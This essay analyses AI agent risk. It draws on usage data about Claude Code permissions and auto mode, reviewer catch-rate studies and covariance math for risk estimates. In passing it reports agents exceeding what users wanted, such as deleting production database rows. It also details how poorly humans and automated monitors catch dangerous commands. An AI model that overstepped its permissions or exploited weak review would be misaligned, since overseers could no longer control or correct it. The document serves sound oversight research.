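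The comparison is between tasks, not models, but it suggests that greater capability could reduce review by leading companies to give agents more complex tasks. Suppose a company splits its agent's calls evenly between simple and complex tasks. At Anthropic's rates, a person is involved in 77 per cent of the calls. If a better model leads the company to raise complex tasks to 80 per cent of calls, involvement drops to 71 per cent, even though the company reviews each kind of task as often as before.

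Anthropic's internal data come closest to linking capability with supervision. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes researchers giving agents more complex tasks and the agents succeeding more often.

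A better agent needs less correcting, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean laxer supervision. Whether Anthropic's staff became less watchful depends on how much the number of failures fell, which can't be calculated just from knowing that the success rate doubled. If success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, failures fell by only a quarter, less than the fall in interventions, so staff intervened less often per failure. If it rose from 40 to 80 per cent, failures fell by two thirds, and staff intervened more often per failure. The two figures also cover different work, because the success rate is for the hardest tasks and the interventions are averaged over all sessions.

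### Settings and defaults

Settings show what users have authorised in advance. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. An allow-rule lets the agent run matching commands without asking. About 5 per cent of users allowed every command. Another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

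The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth would probably have happened without a new model or a change in attitude, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. A count of users who have ever written a rule is therefore weak evidence of how many would write it again.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Auto mode remained optional for the time being on Enterprise plans and for API customers. The new default changed how much autonomy many users granted without requiring them to switch models.

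Auto mode ignores any allow-rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so for nearly half of command-line users, switching to it means more commands are checked, though by a second model rather than a person. Anthropic justified the change of default partly by citing a test in which human reviewers missed most dangerous commands. It also argued that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Capability can therefore affect exposure through a vendor's choice of default, even if users never reconsider how much they trust the model.

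### Which tools agents can use

The data on tools cover more than one company. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for reading data, for reasoning and for acting, which means changing something outside the agent, such as editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the period. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

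Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers that supply the tools. Downloads don't show whether agents called a tool afterwards, which model was running, or whether a person approved its actions. The period also begins in the month Anthropic released the protocol, when it had few users and they were probably unusual. The figures do show developers giving agents more ways to act while models improved. But software tools made up 90 per cent of downloads, and most of the action tools were for medium-stakes work such as file editing.

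In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million tool calls, about 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval. Only 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic can't tell from a call whether, for example, a financial trade went through, so some of these actions may have been simulated.

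Few kinds of task combined high autonomy with high risk. On Anthropic's ten-point scales, agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that monitored the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These are extreme examples, but they fit the survey answers in which practitioners guarded sensitive data more closely than routine work. An estimate that combined the second group's autonomy with the first group's risk would describe almost no deployments in the data.

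### Permissions inside AI developers

AI developers' own staff use the most capable models, often before anyone else. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 after examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their strongest internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

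*A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, a summary by Meyers, the head of the law firm Akerman, reports that these agents worked with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. They typically had much the same permissions as whoever launched them. METR saw no strict, universal limits on agents' permissions at any of the four companies, and no mandatory human review, though one company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits.

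Agents that inherit their user's permissions are a real-world example of γ near zero in Choi's model, because an engineer who switches to a stronger AI model gives it the same accounts and servers as the old one. The risk may still change, since a stronger AI model can do more with the same access.

Meyers also reports a METR survey in which roughly 40 per cent of people who work with frontier agents let them run commands without restriction for low-stakes work. This is probably METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, which asked about permissions and review. The respondents were not a random sample. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The 40 per cent figure is still close to the 48 per cent of Claude Code users whose allow-rules permit almost any command.

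### Time horizons and the deployment overhang

Estimating an elasticity requires a measure of capability to compare with exposure. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. It mostly covers software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

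In February, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It concluded that there was a "significant deployment overhang", meaning the models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, exposure can keep growing for some time after capability stops improving, as users and vendors catch up with what existing models can do. Someone who assumed constant exposure because no new model was due would miss that growth.

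The size of the overhang is hard to judge from those two figures, as Anthropic acknowledges. Five hours is how long the task would take a person, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. A model that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would have no overhang on this comparison. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for many deployers, who would reasonably give the agent shorter tasks than its horizon suggests.

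Benchmarks may exaggerate the horizon as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, including figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the estimates from a different capability index, so the ratios depend on that conversion. But if real work is anywhere near that much harder than test tasks, much of the apparent overhang is capability that users never had. Anthropic's internal results are evidence against this, because its staff intervened less and still got better outcomes.

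### Estimating the elasticity

For changes as large as these, the elasticity is the logarithm of the growth factor in exposure divided by the logarithm of the growth factor in capability. An elasticity of 1 means exposure doubles when capability doubles, and an elasticity of 0.5 means it rises by about 41 per cent.

Claude Code's longest turns grew from about 25 to 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Near the start of that period Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by the end it had released Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists their original horizons as 122 and 289 minutes. That gives:

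ln(45/25) ÷ ln(289/122) = 0.59 ÷ 0.86 = 0.68

When METR ran the same tasks with different testing software, the two horizons were 164 and 270 minutes, which raises the elasticity to 1.18 even though the usage data are the same. Individual models' horizons are too uncertain to support a precise elasticity. METR's original 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

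The trend across many models is steadier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In its January report, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The estimate in its November update, 3.6 months, lies between the two. The table below uses doubling times of 89 and 131 days to calculate the limits for capability growth over each period.

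| Measure of exposure | Change | Period | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code turns, 99.9th percentile | 25 to 45 minutes | About 100 days | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Claude Code turns, median | Steady at about 45 seconds | About 100 days | About 0 |
| Value of the typical Claude Code task | Up 25% | 7 months | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Claude Code users with a shell allow-rule | About 44.5% to 49.5% | 5 weeks | 0.4 to 0.6 |
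| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% to 65% | 15 months | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Monthly output for the median OpenAI researcher | Up 50-fold | 7 months | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The longest turns grew about as fast as capability and the median turn didn't grow, so the elasticity for the same product over the same months is about 1 or about 0, depending on which turns are measured. The highest figure comes from inside OpenAI, where staff were also switching from a chatbot to agents, and it measures volume of work rather than the permissions or length of any one task. The elasticities in the two rows that measure shares can't hold for long, because a share can't pass 100 per cent.

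The right measure depends on the harm being estimated. The median turn length and the number of turns are more relevant for mistakes that are equally likely in any turn. If a harm needs a long unsupervised run, the longest turns are the ones to measure, because an average over all turns would hide nearly all the growth in their length.

Even the figure for the longest turns depends on when the measurement stops. By mid-February 2026, these turns had fallen to about 42 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for the newly released Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With those figures, the elasticity from September to February is about 0.3, although the two horizons come from different versions of METR's tests. The elasticity ranges from 0.15 to 0.54 across the interval for Opus 4.6.

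These differences have a large effect on forecasts. Going from Opus 4.5's original horizon to 27 hours is a 5.6-fold increase. The longest turns would then grow from 45 minutes to about 75 minutes with an elasticity of 0.3, or to about five hours with an elasticity of 1.1. Neither is a real prediction, because the 27-hour figure comes from a new set of tasks, but uncertainty about the elasticity alone could easily make an estimate of how long agents go unsupervised wrong by a factor of four.

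### Correlation, cause and what could separate them

None of these elasticities shows that better models cause deployers to grant more autonomy. Anthropic observed that turn length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each launch if capability alone were driving the increase. It suggested that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The newsletter Latent Space read the same chart a little differently, as a dip when the user base doubled and then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6.

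Smooth growth is decent evidence against new models having an immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. People need time to find out what a new model can do, and they don't all switch on the same day. If a typical user takes two months to trust a model with longer work, and a new model arrives every two months, the effects overlap and their combined effect is steady growth.

Changes in the user base could hide an effect or create the appearance of one. New users are less likely to let the agent run freely, so an influx of them holds down the median even if each existing user is granting more autonomy. An influx of professionals with large projects would lengthen the longest turns even if nobody's habits had changed.

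The clearest sign that capability is not the only cause is that usage differs between people who have the same models available. In the four weeks before 11 June 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of users on business plans and almost all of OpenAI's own workers. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, it should look similar wherever the same model is available. They point instead to access to relevant files, management expectations, workers' skills and whether an organisation has a way to review the results. Product design also matters. In the week before 11 June, agents used an external tool in 60.3 per cent of Codex turns and 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns.

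A better test would follow the same users through a model upgrade and compare them with similar users who kept the old model over the same weeks. In an invented example, the share of sessions that users auto-approve rises from 30 to 38 per cent among those who upgrade and from 30 to 35 per cent among those who don't. If the new model has twice the time horizon, comparing upgraders before and after gives an elasticity of 0.34. But most of that rise would have happened without the upgrade, and adjusting for the other group's growth lowers the elasticity to 0.12.

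The comparison works only if the groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. People who upgrade early are often more enthusiastic about agents, so it would be better for a vendor to offer the new model to a randomly chosen group first. The vendor would also have to keep default settings the same for both groups and track the groups for months, because trust may build slowly. Recording permissions and approvals separately from turn length would show whether users had granted more autonomy or the new model had just worked for longer.

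Default settings may also lengthen turns, and Anthropic's change of default allows a partial test of this. In August 2026, users on some plans got auto mode by default while Enterprise users still had to choose it, and both groups could use the same models. If turns lengthened only in the first group, the default would be the likely reason, provided nothing else changed for just one group. The result would show how much of the growth in exposure vendors can produce through settings alone.

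Only the companies that run these products can currently do such studies. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software work, where users can run the code to check it. Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer takes much more effort, so an elasticity measured on programmers could be too high for those fields.

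## How much protection human review gives

Nominal review is the share of an agent's actions that go to a person for approval, and effective review is the share of harmful actions that a person stops. Usage logs record how often people approve actions, but a risk estimate depends on effective review.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how effective review is. Suppose an agent asks to run 10,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those ten and approves 99.9 per cent. A careless reviewer who rejects 300 harmless commands for being slow or clumsy, but approves all ten dangerous ones, has a lower approval rate of 97 per cent and so looks stricter.

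Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, had put the figure at 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To measure how much protection their review gives, researchers need to show people dangerous commands and count how many they refuse.

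### Anthropic's test with 1,053 reviewers

Before making auto mode the default for many users, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

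The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The fall fits older research on browser warnings, which Salerno and colleagues cite as evidence that repeated exposure reduces attention.

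Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and testers stopped only six of them. Using both checks would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent. If testers and auto mode missed commands independently, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes this independence, so it underestimates the share of commands that pass both checks, giving 9.5 per cent instead of 10.4.

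That error is small because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, but it could be much larger with better reviewers. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of all dangerous commands but only 40 per cent of those the check had missed, multiplying the two miss rates would give 2.2 per cent, when the true figure was 6.6 per cent.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify the new default. With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent is only about two points either way. The larger doubt is whether the test resembles ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, which probably made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The 13.6 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the catch rate of an engineer guarding a live database.

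The automated check's 89 per cent may not hold for real cases either. In March, Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Some of the actions were included because an employee had refused them, so the test can't show whether people would have missed more.

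In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. An attentive user would have known that they had not. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

Data from real sessions also favour auto mode, though less conclusively. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent had done something at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they keep manual approval for work near live systems, those sessions would contain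 more serious harm however well people reviewed them.

### From catch rate to exposure

Let *u* be the share of sessions that run without review and *c* the share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch in the rest. If dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, then:

share of dangerous commands that pass = u + (1 − u)(1 − c) = 1 − (1 − u)c

Nominal review is 1 − u, and effective review is (1 − u)c. In Anthropic's February data, experienced users let the agent run without approval in about twice as many sessions as new users, so the table compares u values of 20 and 40 per cent.

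| Reviewer | Catch rate | Pass if 20% unreviewed | Pass if 40% unreviewed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Automated check | 89% | 29% | 47% | 62% |
| Careful reviewer (invented) | 80% | 36% | 52% | 44% |
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 89% | 92% | 3% |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 96% | 97% | 1% |

If reviewers caught every dangerous command in the sessions they reviewed, doubling the unreviewed share of sessions from 20 to 40 per cent would double the share of dangerous commands that pass. At the testers' catch rate, it raises that share only from about 89 to 92 per cent. Using the unreviewed share to measure exposure would therefore greatly understate the initial exposure and greatly overstate its growth. If capability had doubled over the same period, the elasticity of exposure with respect to capability would be 1 by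 that measure, but only about 0.04 if exposure were measured by the share of dangerous commands that pass.

In the table, the automated check replaces people only in the sessions they used to review. If it covers every session, 11 per cent of dangerous commands pass, or 17 per cent at the miss rate from March. Human approvals would drop to zero, and exposure would fall by more than four fifths, but users would give up some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

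When review is weak, the number of commands agents run can affect risk more than whether anyone reviews them. If 89 per cent of dangerous commands already pass review, abolishing it can increase the number that get through by only 12 per cent. An agent that runs ten times as many commands could make ten times as many dangerous attempts.

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it probably falls as people grant more autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who reported giving agents more autonomy also reported approving more actions without close review. If unreviewed sessions rose from 20 to 40 per cent and the catch rate in the remaining sessions fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that pass would rise from 36 to 70 per cent. With the catch rate still at 80 per cent,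 it would rise to 52 per cent.

In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so we can't use it to calculate how often reviewers catch problems.

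### Checking the finished work

A person who approves commands without checking them may still catch a mistake when reviewing the result. This prevents harm only if the harm has not happened by then, as it already had with the deletion at PocketOS.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it failed the provided tests, and in the rest it passed them but had a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

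This is nearly three times the catch rate in Anthropic's test, but the participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious, since two thirds of their tasks contained a defect. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Long-standing users of an agent, who grant it more autonomy in Anthropic's data, may therefore be no better than new users at spotting its mistakes.

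Participants who met a hidden defect straight after a visible failure fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and across all tasks a visible failure made no difference to how many later defects people caught. If the effect is real, though, a more capable agent would make its reviewers less vigilant, because it would fail visibly less often. Feedback may counteract this, since the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice may explain some of the rise.

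Better displays of the agent's work seem to help less. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. The researchers then redesigned the display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

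### Plans and interruptions

People appear to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. A plan describes the whole job and comes up less often, so reading it takes less effort per decision. Many users seem to want this kind of review. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a system that adjusts how much autonomy a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

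Users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones. A sensible plan may also leave out the command that later does the damage. Reviewing plans offers the most protection when the approach itself is dangerous, such as testing new code on the live database.

Reviewers may also adopt the agent's judgement as their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) is a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) analysed a policy with an AI agent. For each analytical decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose that option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible.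 But only 15 per cent of them mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, so a reviewer's own account may not reveal how much they deferred.

Some users supervise by watching the agent and stepping in, which approval figures don't measure. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for less experienced users. This is an increase of about 80 per cent, close to the doubling in auto-approved sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the difference, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

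The reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do. Anthropic used a model to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users made another 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they give context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns, and only some of that input would prevent harm.

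The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These stops let a person intervene without watching constantly, but they depend on the model to stop when it should. An estimate that attributes them to the reviewer's vigilance would overstate the protection human review gives with a model that asks less often.

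Some direct evidence shows that supervision helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied manipulative website designs, such as defaults that work against the user. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. However, supervisors focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page, so they may be worse at catching harm elsewhere.

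## How multiplying separate averages makes the risk too low

People estimating risk usually get capability figures from tests and exposure figures from usage data, so they often have an average for each but no data on how the two are related. If more capable systems also have more exposure, multiplying the averages gives a risk estimate that is too low, even when both averages are correct.

### The covariance term

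Suppose C is the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds, X is a measure of exposure, and both vary from task to task. E[C] and E[X] are their averages over all tasks. For a single task, C = E[C] + c and X = E[X] + x, where c and x are its distances above or below the averages. Multiplying these out gives:

CX = E[C]E[X] + E[C]x + E[X]c + cx

Over all tasks, c and x each average zero, because the distances above the average cancel those below it. The two middle terms therefore disappear. The average of cx is the covariance of C and X, so:

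E[CX] = E[C]E[X] + Cov(C,X)

The true average risk is the product of the averages plus the covariance. If tasks with above-average capability mostly have above-average exposure, c and x mostly have the same sign and the covariance is positive. Multiplying the averages leaves out this positive term, so the estimate is too low.

Dividing both sides by E[C]E[X] gives the size of the error:

true risk ÷ product of averages = 1 + ρ × v_C × v_X

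Here ρ is the correlation between C and X, and each v is the standard deviation of C or X (roughly, its typical distance from the average) divided by its average. If both v's are 0.2, even a perfect correlation adds only 4 per cent to the risk. If both are 2, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the risk. A weak correlation can therefore raise the risk more than a strong one if C and X vary more across systems.

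Banks have the same problem when they price the risk that a trading partner defaults. A common shortcut is to multiply the chance of default by the expected exposure, the amount the partner would owe. *Accelerated Computations of Sensitivities for xVA* (2022) points out that the same factors may influence both. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when exposure rises as default becomes more likely, and right-way risk when it falls.

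Better Regulation's *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk* sets out two forms of wrong-way risk that banking rules distinguish. General wrong-way risk comes from market-wide factors, and specific wrong-way risk from the nature of the transactions with one partner. AI deployment has rough equivalents of both. The general form can arise when models improve across the industry while adoption spreads for other reasons, and the specific form when a deployer gives a particular model more access because it performs well.

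*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate harm from the misuse of AI, with cyberattacks as the main example. For computational reasons, the method leaves out the covariance between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although a higher chance of success should attract more attackers.

### A fleet of two models

A hypothetical company gives 90 per cent of its tasks to a weak model and 10 per cent to a strong one. Harm occurs when a harmful attempt succeeds in a task with high permissions, and attempts are equally common in all tasks. Each model's contribution to the risk is its share of the company's tasks, multiplied by the chance that a harmful attempt by that model succeeds and by the fraction of its tasks that have high permissions.

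| | Share of tasks | Success chance | High-permission share | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 90% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Strong model | 10% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0180 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 0.039 (average) | 0.15 (average) | 0.0189 (total) |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.039 × 0.15 = 0.00585, which is about 3.2 times too low. The missing 0.01305 is the covariance. The company should expect 189 harmful events per 10,000 attempts, but this estimate implies about 59.

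Across the fleet's tasks, the correlation between success chance and high permissions is only 0.42, almost the same as in the earlier example of 100 deployments. The error is larger here, though, because the strong model is rare and its success chance is 30 times the weak model's.

The same mistake can lead the company to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose it can either remove high permissions from the weak model altogether or cut the strong model's high-permission share from 0.6 to 0.1.

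| Change | Fall in product of averages | Fall in true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weak model's high permissions | 60% | 5% |
| Cut the strong model's high-permission share to 0.1 | 33% | 79% |

The strong model accounts for 95 per cent of the risk. But if the company judged by the product of averages, it would restrict the weak model, because that model handles most of the high-permission tasks.

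The size of the error also depends on how far the company has moved to the strong model:

| Strong model's share of tasks | True risk | Product of averages | True risk ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.0189 | 0.0059 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.0905 | 0.0543 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.1621 | 0.1491 | 1.1 |

The ratio peaks at about 3.3, when the strong model has around 7 per cent of the tasks. The relative error is therefore largest early in a rollout, when the company might still be deciding how much access to give the new model. The absolute error is largest when each model has half the tasks.

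More precise averages wouldn't help. Ferson (1996) explains in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, a critique of simulation in risk analysis, that two separate probabilities only set limits on the chance that both events happen. That chance can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and it can be as low as zero if they add up to less than one. In the fleet, 10 per cent of tasks use the strong model and 15 per cent have high permissions, so anywhere from none to 10 per cent of tasks could combine the two. With the same averages, the risk could therefore be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0305.

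Reviews that assess each contributing factor separately leave a similar gap. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They didn't formally model how the properties jointly contribute to a loss of control, which they list as a limitation.

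### When capability and exposure vary by large factors

Most fleets have more than two kinds of system, and their capability and exposure may each vary by a large factor. Analysts often describe such quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. Let m_C and s_C be the mean and standard deviation of ln C, let m_X and s_X be the same for ln X, and let ρ now be the correlation between the two logarithms.

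The average of a lognormal quantity is exp(m + s²/2). If the two logarithms jointly follow a bell curve, their sum, ln(CX), also follows one, with mean m_C + m_X and variance s_C² + s_X² + 2ρs_Cs_X. The average of the product is therefore:

E[CX] = exp(m_C + m_X + s_C²/2 + s_X²/2 + ρs_Cs_X)

The product of the separate averages is the same expression without the last term, so:

true risk ÷ product of averages = exp(ρ × s_C × s_X)

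| Correlation ρ | Spreads s_C and s_X | True risk ÷ product of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.74 |

With a spread of 1, 90 per cent of values lie between about a fifth of the median and five times the median. With a spread of 1.5, they lie between about a twelfth and twelve times the median. Spreads this large are plausible for exposure. In January 2026, Claude Code's 99.9th-percentile turn lasted over 45 minutes, about 60 times the median. If turn lengths were lognormal, that would imply a spread of about 1.3. But turn length is only one part of exposure, and it also varies a lot between tasks given to the same model.

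The small error in the first row agrees with older work on simulation in risk assessment. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) write that, for products of lognormal quantities, correlation has little effect on the main part of the distribution unless the correlation and variances are large. *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty* (Smith, Ryan and Evans, 1992) derives formulas to help analysts decide when they can safely ignore correlation.

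Bukowski and colleagues also found that the choice of distribution probably affects the result more than whether the analyst includes correlations, which is a reason not to take the lognormal ratios too literally. A probability of success can't exceed 100 per cent, but a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 per cent and a spread of 1.5 puts about one value in a thousand above that limit. The formula is better suited to quantities with no upper limit, such as hours of unsupervised work, than to probabilities.

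Splitting exposure into more factors adds more correlations that an estimator can miss. With several lognormal factors, the product of the averages is too low by a factor of exp(x), where x is the sum, over every pair of factors, of their correlation times their two spreads. For example, suppose an estimator multiplies average capability, number of tasks and task length. If each has a spread of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the result is too low by a factor of exp(1.8), or about six.

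Correlation between two quantities can change the chance of an extreme outcome much more than it changes the average. In one of Ferson's examples, two lognormal quantities have medians of 2 and 5 and spreads of about 0.1 and 0.2. If they are independent, their product exceeds 14 in 6.5 per cent of cases. If an analyst knows nothing about how they depend on each other, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 25 per cent. If their logarithms are perfectly correlated, the average product is only 2 per cent higher than under independence, but the chance of exceeding 14 doubles to about 13 per cent. An estimate that ignores correlation could therefore be nearly right about average harm but badly wrong about rare, severe harms.

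### Systems in use and uncertain forecasts

The averages for the fleet cover tasks at one time. A forecaster also has to average over possible futures. If AI progress is fast, next year's systems may have both higher capability and wider permissions than if it is slow. Capability and permissions are then correlated across the possible futures, even if every system within any one future has the same permissions. The covariance formula applies in both cases, but the averages are over different things and require different evidence.

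A related problem arises in nuclear engineering when analysts estimate several components' failure rates from the same data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the resulting link between the estimates "state-of-knowledge correlation". In its example, a system fails if two similar valves both fail to open. The average estimate of each valve's failure chance is 0.0015, and squaring that gives 0.00000225 for the system. But if the true chance is higher than analysts think, it is higher for both valves. Allowing for this gives a system failure chance of 0.000006, about 2.7 times as high.

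The valve calculation applies the covariance formula to a quantity and itself, which gives E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X), where Var(X) is the variance of X. Capability and exposure are different quantities, so they should be less strongly correlated than the failure rates of two valves that share a single unknown rate.

The NRC also warns that analysts who ignore the correlation may discard a scenario because its estimated frequency falls below their cutoff. In the two-model fleet, an assessor with a cutoff of 0.01 would likewise drop the risk after calculating it as 0.00585, although its true value is 0.0189.

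Both kinds of correlation can be present at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks the strong model is equally likely to handle 10 per cent or 50 per cent of the fleet's tasks next year.

| Scenario | Average success chance | Average high-permission share | Product of averages | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rollout (10%) | 0.039 | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 0.0189 |
| Fast rollout (50%) | 0.155 | 0.35 | 0.0543 | 0.0905 |
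| Mean of the two scenarios | 0.097 | 0.25 | 0.0301 | 0.0547 |

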